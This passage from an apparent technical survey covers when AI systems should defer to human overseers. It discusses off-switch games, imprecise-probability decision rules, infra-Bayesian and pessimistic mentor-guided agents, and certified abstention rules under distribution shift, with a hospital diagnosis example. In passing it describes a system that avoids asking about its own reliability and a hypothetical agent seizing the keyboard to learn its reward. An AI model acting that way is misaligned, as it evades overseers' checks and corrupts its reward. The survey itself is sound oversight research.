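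The hospital could instead ask the doctor only to approve or veto the model's diagnosis, as in the off-switch game, with a veto leaving the patient on the standing protocol. Suppose the doctor judges between 75% and 95% of the model's diagnoses correctly, whether they are right or wrong. In the worst case, the doctor approves 75% of the right diagnoses and 25% of the wrong ones, so deferring is worth

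0.765 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.235 × 0.25 − 0.1 ≈ 0.24.

A doctor with the same range of accuracy is now worth consulting, because harm requires both the model and the doctor to be wrong. This advantage shrinks if the same X-rays mislead both of them. If the doctor approves only 75% of the right diagnoses, the veto is worth having only if the doctor also catches about half of the wrong ones.

### Learning what the person wants

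The original game doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs about u come from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the robot forms them. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed player, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the person's choices between pairs of acts, which the robot uses to estimate how much the person values a new act compared with the status quo. The robot can then carry out the new act, keep the status quo, or let the person choose. The person's choices are noisy, so mistakes are more common when the two acts are close in value.

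Let m be the new act's estimated advantage, q the standard deviation of the robot's uncertainty about that advantage, and n the standard deviation of the noise in the person's comparison. The paper's formula for the value of deferring, measured relative to the status quo, simplifies to

m·Φ(m/s) + (q²/s)·φ(m/s), with s = √(q² + n²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Carrying out the new act is worth m. For m = 1, the formula gives:

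| Robot's uncertainty, q | Person's noise, n | Value of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.08 | Defer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Defer |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Act |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 | Act |

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern. If the person makes no mistakes, deferring is always optimal, although it only ties with the best alternative when the robot is certain. If the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal, because the robot can learn nothing from a veto and expects every veto of a good act to be an error. If the person makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers.

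In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty with differing accuracy led to similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty may be enough for deciding whether to defer.

If communication carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of its choice will avoid deferring, even to a person who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalize messages. But a doctor's time has a real cost, so a hospital ward that set the penalty to zero would be deliberately subsidizing oversight.

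In another version of the game, the person can't distinguish between acts whose values are close, and says so. Deferring then has two possible payoffs. Under one criterion, the robot defers if the lower payoff is at least as good as both alternatives, while the other requires this only of the higher payoff. The two criteria resemble the Hurwicz criterion with α = 1 and α = 0, respectively.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

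When a person has to choose between incomparable options, their choices can look like mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a person who weighs two conflicting values, using weights that vary somewhat from one occasion to the next.

Suppose a clinician cares about a patient's recovery and about antibiotic resistance. Treatment scores 2 points better than no treatment on recovery and 1 point worse on resistance. The clinician gives each value a weight of one half on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the paper's approximation, the clinician chooses treatment about 95% of the time. If treatment were better on both values, the clinician would always choose it.

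A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the 5% as errors. If it is also certain of that function, it will never defer to this clinician. A robot that tracks its uncertainty may still defer, but the apparent errors weaken its reason to do so. In the second hotel example, an expected-utility maximizer stopped deferring at an error rate of 1.2%.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is clearly better. But acting and stopping may also be undominated, which leaves the robot undecided. They expect, but do not prove, that robots will defer more often in this setting, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

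The robot in that model can still have precise probabilities, since only the person's preferences are incomplete. With a credal set, the system's beliefs are imprecise instead. In both cases, the system must decide what to do when no option is clearly better.

### Deferring when options are incomparable

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, drops the requirement that a decision maker rank every pair of acts. The decision maker prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a set. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls this a unanimity rule, because the distributions could be the opinions of experts who all have to agree. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision maker keeps to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. He considers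 inertia consistent with rationality but not implied by it.

This suggests a rival to the Choquet rule. If designers make deferring the status quo, the model hands over every case in which neither answering nor abstaining is better under every plausible distribution. In the running example, answering is worth between −0.175 and 0.575. With the doctor's accuracy between 75% and 95%, deferring is worth between −0.35 and 0.65. If the two accuracies can vary independently, neither option is always better than the other, and neither is always better or worse than abstaining. The rules then give these decisions:

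| Rule | Doctor right 85% of the time | Doctor right 75–95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choquet with α = 1 | Defer | Abstain |
| Unanimity, status quo is abstaining | Defer | Abstain |
| Unanimity, status quo is deferring | Defer | Defer |
| Unanimity, status quo is answering | Answer | Answer |

The choice of status quo settles every case that the evidence leaves open. A hospital may have good reasons to make deferring the status quo, such as keeping a person accountable for each diagnosis. Those reasons have to come from outside the theory, because the credal set is the same in the last three rows.

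The first two rows agree because of a more general connection between the rules. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) study how to complete a unanimity ranking. They prove that maxmin expected utility is the only completion that is transitive and continuous, respects every unanimous preference, and favours a sure payoff whenever an uncertain act is not unanimously at least as good.

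In the ward example, answering is better than any sure payoff below −0.175 under every distribution, but for any sure payoff above −0.175, there is at least one distribution under which answering is not better. The completed ranking must therefore treat answering as exactly as good as a sure −0.175. By the same reasoning, deferring is as good as a sure −0.35, so answering ranks above deferring by transitivity. So a designer who accepts the default to certainty when the alternative is abstaining must also accept the worst-case ranking of the model and the doctor.

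Combining that default with a second one in favour of the doctor creates a cycle. Suppose the ward could also transfer the patient, at a sure payoff of −0.25. The second default ranks deferring above answering, answering beats the transfer under every distribution, and the default to certainty ranks the transfer above deferring. In Bewley's theory, the decision-maker avoids acting on such cycles by having one status quo at a time and leaving it only for an option that is better under every distribution. A hospital that wants the rival rule should therefore fix the status quo before it sees the options for a particular patient.

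*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) offers another theory of incomplete preference, in which a decision maker has several "selves", each with its own set of beliefs, and the combined ranking can be both incomplete and intransitive. The rule in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) is stricter than Bewley's, since the decision maker prefers one act to another only if the first act's worst case is better than the second's best case. When the status quo is a sure payoff, this model can explain more patterns of choice than Bewley's.

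However, the twofold rule has a serious flaw when used for oversight. Suppose a doctor who never errs can veto the model's diagnosis with no downside, and the model's accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.95. Deferring is worth at least 0.70, but answering could be worth as much as 0.75, so the rule does not prefer deferring, even though deferring does at least as well in every state. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, and the argument from the off-switch game does not apply to it.

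Bewley's rule with deferring as the status quo keeps that argument but has a different weakness. The less the hospital knows about the doctor, the wider the range for deferring, and the harder it is for any alternative to be unanimously better. Ignorance about the overseer thus favors deferring under this rule, whereas it counts against deferring under the Choquet rule with α = 1. Even if the doctor's accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, the model would still hand over the case. A hospital that adopts the rule could guard against this by no longer treating deferring as the status quo when the lower bound on the doctor's accuracy falls below a set minimum.

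## Repeated decisions, updating and asking for help

So far, we have treated each decision separately. On a ward, however, patients arrive one after another, and a system can often ask a question before deciding, such as which scanner took the image. Getting the answer to a free question never lowers an expected-utility maximizer's expected utility, but it can leave an ambiguity-averse system worse off.

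### How information can reverse a plan

In Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, a system that judges bets by their worst case prefers "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose lowest chance is 1/3. Now someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the choice is between blue and red. If the urn holds k blue balls, red has a chance of 30/(30 + k), which is at least 1/3. Blue has a chance of k/(30 + k), which can be 0. The system therefore switches to red:

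| Lowest chance of winning | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, when yellow also wins | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 |

A system that makes this switch wins if the ball is red or yellow, so it ends up with the bet it rejected at the start.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that the problem is not limited to the worst-case rule. After "not yellow", the remaining choice is the same whether or not yellow would have paid. A rule that depends only on what can still happen must therefore give the same colour in both cases. But Ellsberg's pattern requires red when yellow pays nothing and blue when yellow pays, so no such rule can produce both choices.

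### A free question that lowers the score

The same thing can happen on the ward. Suppose the pneumonia model is right for 85% of patients. Half of the X-rays come from an old scanner and half from a new one, and nobody knows how the errors divide between them. The accuracy on either scanner could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, as long as the two average 85%. With the usual payoffs, answering without knowing the scanner has an expected payoff of 0.25.

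If the model first asks which scanner took the image, its accuracy might be as low as 0.75 whichever reply it gets. The worst case for answering is then −0.25, so the model abstains and scores 0. Statisticians call this dilation, because every possible reply widens the range of probabilities.

A system that foresees this will not ask, and would give up as much as 0.25 points per patient to avoid getting the reply. A Bayesian system has no reason to avoid it, because its estimates for the two scanners must average 0.85. Always answering is therefore still worth 0.25 points on average after the question, and the reply can only reveal a better option.

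This is the aversion to information that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to and Siniscalchi defends. In this example, the information would make the system lose a plan worth 0.25. The objection still matters for oversight, because here the system has reason to avoid a question about its own reliability.

### Ways to keep the plan

The simplest fix is commitment, which means that the system chooses a plan before it asks and engineers make the program carry it out. In the urn example, the system keeps its 2/3 chance, and on the ward it answers no matter which scanner took the image. But someone must list the possible replies in advance, and a doctor who reviews a single case will see an answer whose worst case is negative.

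Committing also means giving up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) notes that policymakers, for example in health care, may need to abandon this principle if they care about how a decision was reached as well as its outcome.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, restrict the set of distributions instead. They call a set rectangular if it contains every combination of a plausible distribution over the replies and plausible beliefs after each reply. They prove that a system using maxmin expected utility at every stage never reverses a plan if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

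On the ward, a rectangular set must include an accuracy of 0.75 on both scanners, even though the known average of 0.85 rules this out. The worst case for always answering is therefore −0.25 from the start. The system abstains both before and after seeing the question, so it never reverses its decision, but it gives up the expected gain of 0.25 from always answering.

In the urn example, if all 60 unknown balls are blue, the drawn ball is certainly not yellow. If none are blue, a ball that is not yellow is certainly red. A rectangular set must combine these two beliefs, so it includes a distribution under which the ball is certain to be red, although only a third of the balls are. The value of "blue or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. Epstein and Schneider work through a narrower range and acknowledge that consistency requires reversing Ellsberg's choice.

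They consider rectangular sets natural when beliefs concern one step at a time, as when a price goes up or down each day and the chance of a rise lies in a known interval. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. A set that is rectangular when the system first learns whether the ball is yellow may not be when it first learns whether the ball is red. This is awkward for a system that chooses its own questions, because its choices affect that order.

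Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set but update only part of it. In their example, with the colours renamed to match, the chance of blue lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Once the system learns "not yellow", Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow pays nothing, the plan was to bet on red, so the system keeps only the distributions that give red a chance of at least 1/2. If yellow pays, the plan was to bet on blue, so it keeps only those that give red at most 1/2.

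Keeping only the distribution that gives red exactly 1/2 is not enough, as Hanany and Klibanoff show by adding a third option that pays 19/36 on both red and blue. To stay with red, the system now needs a chance of red of at least 19/36, and to stay with blue it needs a chance of red of at most 17/36. No single set of distributions meets both conditions, so beliefs after the news have to depend on the plan. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other theories, including the smooth model.

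In the scanner example, a system that used this method and planned to answer every patient would respond to "old scanner" by dropping every distribution that puts the old scanner's accuracy below 0.8. If the reply were "new scanner", it would do the same for the new one. This lets the system stick to its plan, but it is hard to defend as a report of what the system has learned.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

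Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that AI safety researchers including Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, also preserves the plan, but without dropping any distributions. Each hypothesis has a probability measure μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan at

λ × (expected payoff under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out a branch, the update removes that branch from the measure and adds the payoff the plan would have earned there to b. The system then ranks its options by their lowest value across all hypotheses.

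Suppose again that the urn holds k blue balls and that yellow pays 1. Learning "not yellow" rules out the yellow branch and adds its chance, (60 − k)/90, to the offset. Betting on blue is worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 2/3 for every k. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 1/3 when k is 60, so the system stays with blue. If yellow paid nothing, the offset would be zero, and the system would choose red because its worst-case value would be 1/3, compared with 0 for blue. The update therefore reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices.

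Counting payoffs from a branch that did not occur is easier to defend when decisions repeat. If the model does badly on the old scanner, it must do well on the new one, and the next patient may be scanned there. Abstaining on both scanners lowers the total payoff by an average of 250 points per 1,000 patients, whatever the true accuracies are.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in small problems

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept implementation of such an agent. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has probabilities for them. Otherwise it keeps them separate and uses the worst. It only needs to store the corner points of its set, because updating never creates new ones. At each step, it computes the lowest value of every candidate policy, follows the policy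 whose lowest value is highest, and updates. With a single hypothesis, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The first test of ambiguity had two levers. The chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and it could change every round. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first lever kept giving more rewards, since an adversary might be using them as a lure. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with evenly spread beliefs would also choose the second lever, so this test mainly shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior.

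Another test is more informative. One lever paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
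|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, but far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. A designer who fears a wrong prior could instead give a Bayesian agent a deliberately pessimistic prior, which made it behave almost identically to the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds.

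The theory also covers environments that react to the policy. On the ward, doctors may adapt to how often the model defers. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time when the model hands over a tenth of its cases, but only 80% of the time when it hands over half. If each consultation deducts 0.1 points, deferring earns an average of 0.4 points per case when the model defers a tenth of the time and −0.1 when it defers half the time. A rule that evaluates each case separately and assumes 90% accuracy could hand over half the cases and lose an average of 0.1 points on each. To avoid this, the system has to compare whole policies.

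Aryal and colleagues tested this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor, who has read the agent's policy, expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and faced no ambiguity. It succeeded by comparing policies, which an expected-utility maximizer could also do.

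The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing state, so an action cannot alter the situation the agent faces at its next decision. None of the tests is structured like the urn problem, where new information could reverse a plan, so the main purpose of the update rule remains untested. The agents also have nobody to ask for help.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

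Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case choice with the option of asking. Their agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. It does the same for models of a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At every step, the agent does the following:

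1. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. Values are discounted future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to its beliefs, and computes what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world.
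4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose there are four world-models and two possible policies:

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of new treatment | Value of standard treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
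| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers the first two models and chooses the new treatment, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model, which lowers the new treatment's worst case to 0.1, so it prefers the standard treatment at 0.5. If the random draw then puts the mentor's value at 0.9, the gap is 0.4. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.2.

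Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run, and the chance that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

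Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is not too complex to detect, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a "doomed" model, which agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the doomed model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that leads to E has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor, without anyone having to describe E or recognize it as bad.

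The required β can be very close to 1. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, keeping the chance below 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act first, while the agent only learns, can raise the probability of the true model. If that probability rises to 0.5, a β of 0.99995 is enough. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will leave a beneficial new treatment to the mentor too.

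They suggest informally that pessimism could also help when the reward function is uncertain. An agent may be unable to tell whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or the number they type in. A Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would assign this experiment no more value than it has under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very little.

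All of these results assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance results also assume that the mentor's policy is among the policies the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter meet the first condition with a class as broad as all computable worlds, but this makes the agent's calculations intractable. The performance results also don't limit how long the agent may take to match the mentor or stop asking for help. Because the agent recomputes its set of models and its plan at every step, nothing in the design prevents reversals like the one in the urn example.

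### Similarity in place of a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent with no prior over worlds. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. A 99.9% chance per decision leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 decisions. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's choices.

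The system can apply what it learned in one case to another under an assumption called local generalization, which says that using the mentor's action from a similar case adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the cases. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose cases fall at random on a line with 10,000 sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million cases must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If the constant is 1, an average mistake carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance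 of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. A learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's past choices. If the new case is too far from every case where the mentor took that action, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it follows the proposal. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. As the number of decisions grows, both the share of cases where it asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

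Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to actions with permanent consequences, where the agent must also earn rewards. In their example, one of two unlabelled actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so no agent can reliably choose well without help.

They measure success by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. Results like Cohen and Hutter's instead compare the two from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent trapped in the low-reward state counts as matching the mentor, who could do no better from there. When the two are run separately, the agent's average shortfall per step still approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

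The guarantees are weak when cases have many features. With n dimensions and T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of cases with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

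The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new case is from earlier ones. Like Cohen and Hutter's results on performance, these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that misses 15% of pneumonias meets the standard if the doctor also misses 15%.

### Requests that come too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on levels like the test levels, served as the mentor.

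The researchers first let the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. All five measures of uncertainty they tried improved results, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent seldom asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, which would have been too late if the mistake were irreversible.

Software that detects unusual observations did better than the five measures of uncertainty, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. Asking for help at random moments worked about as well as this software and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early in the level.

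To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels, which real designers usually cannot do. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. This is probably because the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward.

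The same blind spot would undermine any rule that measures unfamiliarity by distance within a network's representation, including the local credal sets described earlier. The experiment used only one game, and the researchers did not deduct points from the agents' scores for asking for help, so it cannot show how often a hospital's model should defer. But it supports sending a small share of cases to a doctor at random, in addition to those the rule selects. Random referrals can catch errors on patients whom the model wrongly treats as familiar.

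## Testing an abstention rule under distribution shift

Random referrals can expose a rule's errors once a hospital is using it. A test on shifted data can expose some of them before then, provided the test also shows when a rule looks safe only because it rarely answers.

### What a test should report

Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A rule that never answers makes no errors, so neither number means much alone. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and abstaining 0, the average score per case is

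coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × selective risk].

This gives 0.51 again for the company's model in the first section, with L = 4 and a cut-off of 0.8. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots the whole curve of risk against coverage for a system that checks scientific evidence.

Comparing the risks of two rules is fair only at equal coverage, because the cases a system answers tend to be easier than average. *SIFT* (2026) reports this problem with its own system, which checks the reasoning that language models write out. The system abstained on 51% of cases, and long pieces of reasoning and ones that ended in a wrong answer were overrepresented among them.

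If a person takes over the remaining cases, the test should include that person's errors. Suppose the model answers 70% of patients with a 5% error rate and a doctor sees the rest. The doctor would misdiagnose 10% of all patients but misdiagnoses 20% of these harder ones. The combined error rate is then 3.5% + 6% = 9.5%, hardly better than the doctor alone. Using the doctor's 10% overall rate for the deferred patients would have predicted 6.5%.

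Finally, if designers promise a limit on selective risk, the test should count how often the rule exceeds it, because an average can hide violations. For example, if the error rate is 2% at each of three hospitals and 24% at a fourth, the average is 7.5%, which is within a 10% limit even though the fourth hospital far exceeds it. Testers need all of these figures separately for familiar and shifted data.

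### How a certified limit can fail

Designers can use labelled cases kept out of training to certify that the selective risk stays within a limit. One method, Learn-then-Test, tests cut-offs from the strictest to the most permissive. For each, it computes an upper bound on the selective risk that holds with, say, 90% confidence. It stops at the first cut-off whose bound exceeds the limit and uses the one before it. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed risk is 5% and the bound is about 7.6%, which meets a limit of 10% but not one of 5%. Even with no errors, certification takes 22 answers for a 10% limit and 45 for a 5% limit.

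The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that old and new cases could swap places without changing the probability of the data. Distribution shift breaks this condition, even when only the mix of patients changes. Suppose that 80% of the cases the model answered during certification had simple images, with a 4% error rate, and 20% had complex images, with a 20% error rate. The selective risk was 7.2%. If 70% of the answered cases at a new hospital have complex images, the risk is 15.2%, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind of image.

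The model can also become less accurate at the same stated confidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested how a model's confidence changes when it gets less information. With 18 frames per video, raising the confidence cut-off from 0 to 0.71 lowered the risk from 23.6% to 9.4%, at a coverage of 63.7%. With only 6 frames, the median confidence was still 0.9. At a fixed cut-off, coverage fell by just 10–15% and the risk stayed similar, but a confidence score that barely changes when two thirds of the evidence is removed offers little protection if even more is lost.

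### Abstention rules on nine shifted datasets

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, ran a much broader test. They used language models that choose from a list of options and assign a probability to each. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, three times each on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and science questions. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on familiar data and in the nine shifted environments:

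| Test data | What is different | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Nothing | 78.5 | 91.4 |
| Banking77 | 77 kinds of customer request | 19.2 | 56.3 |
| Twitter-Fin | 20 financial news topics | 38.2 | 59.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects | 46.5 | 71.3 |
| AG News, 10:1 | Some topics more common | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| AG News, 100:1 | Some topics far more common | 89.0 | 87.4 |
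| CLINC150 | Half the requests fit no listed category | 71.5 | 86.2 |
| Rotated options | Order of the options | 76.8 | 89.9 |
| Reworded options | Names of the options | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Extra option | A near-duplicate wrong answer | 69.3 | 89.1 |

The researchers compared several abstention rules and certified the cut-offs for most of them with Learn-then-Test. Under the simplest rule, the system answers if the top option's probability is high enough. A second rule uses conformal prediction to build a set of plausible options, and the system answers only if the set contains exactly one. A third uses several signals to estimate the chance of an error, including the top probability, its lead over the next option and the number of options.

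The full SHIFT-JEV rule adds further signals, such as whether the model would rather write something other than a listed option. It certifies its cut-off on familiar data and can switch to a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs. After seeing the results, the researchers also tried using the stricter cut-off for every input. With a 10% limit on selective risk, the rules performed as follows on shifted data. A violation is a test in which the risk exceeded the limit, out of 27 tests per model (nine environments times three training runs):

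| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B | Risk, 0.6B | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 4B | Risk, 4B | Violations, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal set | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned error score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| Stricter cut-off for all inputs | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

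Certification at 90% confidence allows a rule to fail one test in ten even without a shift, or 2.7 of the 27 tests. Only the last rule comes close to that for both models, and Saeed and colleagues say it needs confirmation on other shifts because they found it afterwards. The conformal rule did badly partly because it controls how often its set of options misses the right one, which differs from the error rate among answers. The 27 tests are not independent because they share questions across training runs.

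The average risks make cautious rules look better than they are. They appear to count an environment with no answers as having zero risk, since a rule that never answered had an average risk of 0. With a limit of 5%, the full rule had no violations for either model, but it answered none of the small model's shifted questions and only 1.4% of the larger model's. In five of the six training runs, it also abstained on every familiar question.

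The extra signals didn't help every model. On Phi-4-mini, which is from another family and which the researchers did not fine-tune, the plain top-probability rule had no violations at the 10% limit. The full rule's risk there was 7.9%, compared with 5.2% for the learned error score.

In a tenth environment, the list of options omitted the correct one, so every answer was wrong. The full rule abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model, and with the larger model the rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. This rate measures how well the rule handles the earlier problem of an incomplete list of states.

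Monitoring a stream of decisions can catch some shifts that don't show in individual decisions. When the topics of AG News changed in frequency, alarms based on confidence or on unfamiliar inputs almost never went off. Another alarm, which compared how often the model predicted each topic before and after the change, detected 95% of these shifts with the small model and 99% with the larger one. It also went off in 6% and 10% of streams without a shift, respectively. Switching to a stricter cut-off after an alarm lowered the share of MMLU streams that broke the limit from 98% to 44% with the small model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one.

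### When no threshold is strict enough

On Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, 30–60% of the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong. With L = 4, those answers would average between −0.5 and −2 points each. Each dataset has 500 test questions, so this group contains only about 25, and a stricter cut-off would leave almost nothing to answer. With such a score, a threshold can prevent these losses only by making the rule abstain on every question.

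A neo-additive capacity with a constant δ can't help either, because it keeps the questions in the same order. Under this kind of shift, the system needs a score that ranks its errors better or a model that makes fewer errors. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) also studies when stricter confidence cut-offs steadily help and when they can do harm, but in systems that rank items.

The rules in the table differed mostly in where they put the cut-off, not in how they ranked the questions. For the small model, both the top probability and the learned score ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one about 75% of the time. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the learned score broke the limit less often because it accounted for the number of options, so a single cut-off worked better across tasks.

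New labelled data helped the model more than it helped the abstention rule. After further training, the small model's accuracy on Banking77 averaged 54.7%, but in the one run the researchers checked, no cut-off passed certification on 160 new cases. On Twitter-Fin, the rule let the model answer five of 400 questions, and the model got two wrong. Even on the familiar tasks, the risk was now 11.6%, above the limit. The exception was CLINC150, where the model answered 44.5% of questions with a risk of 4.5%.

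### How much data a threshold costs

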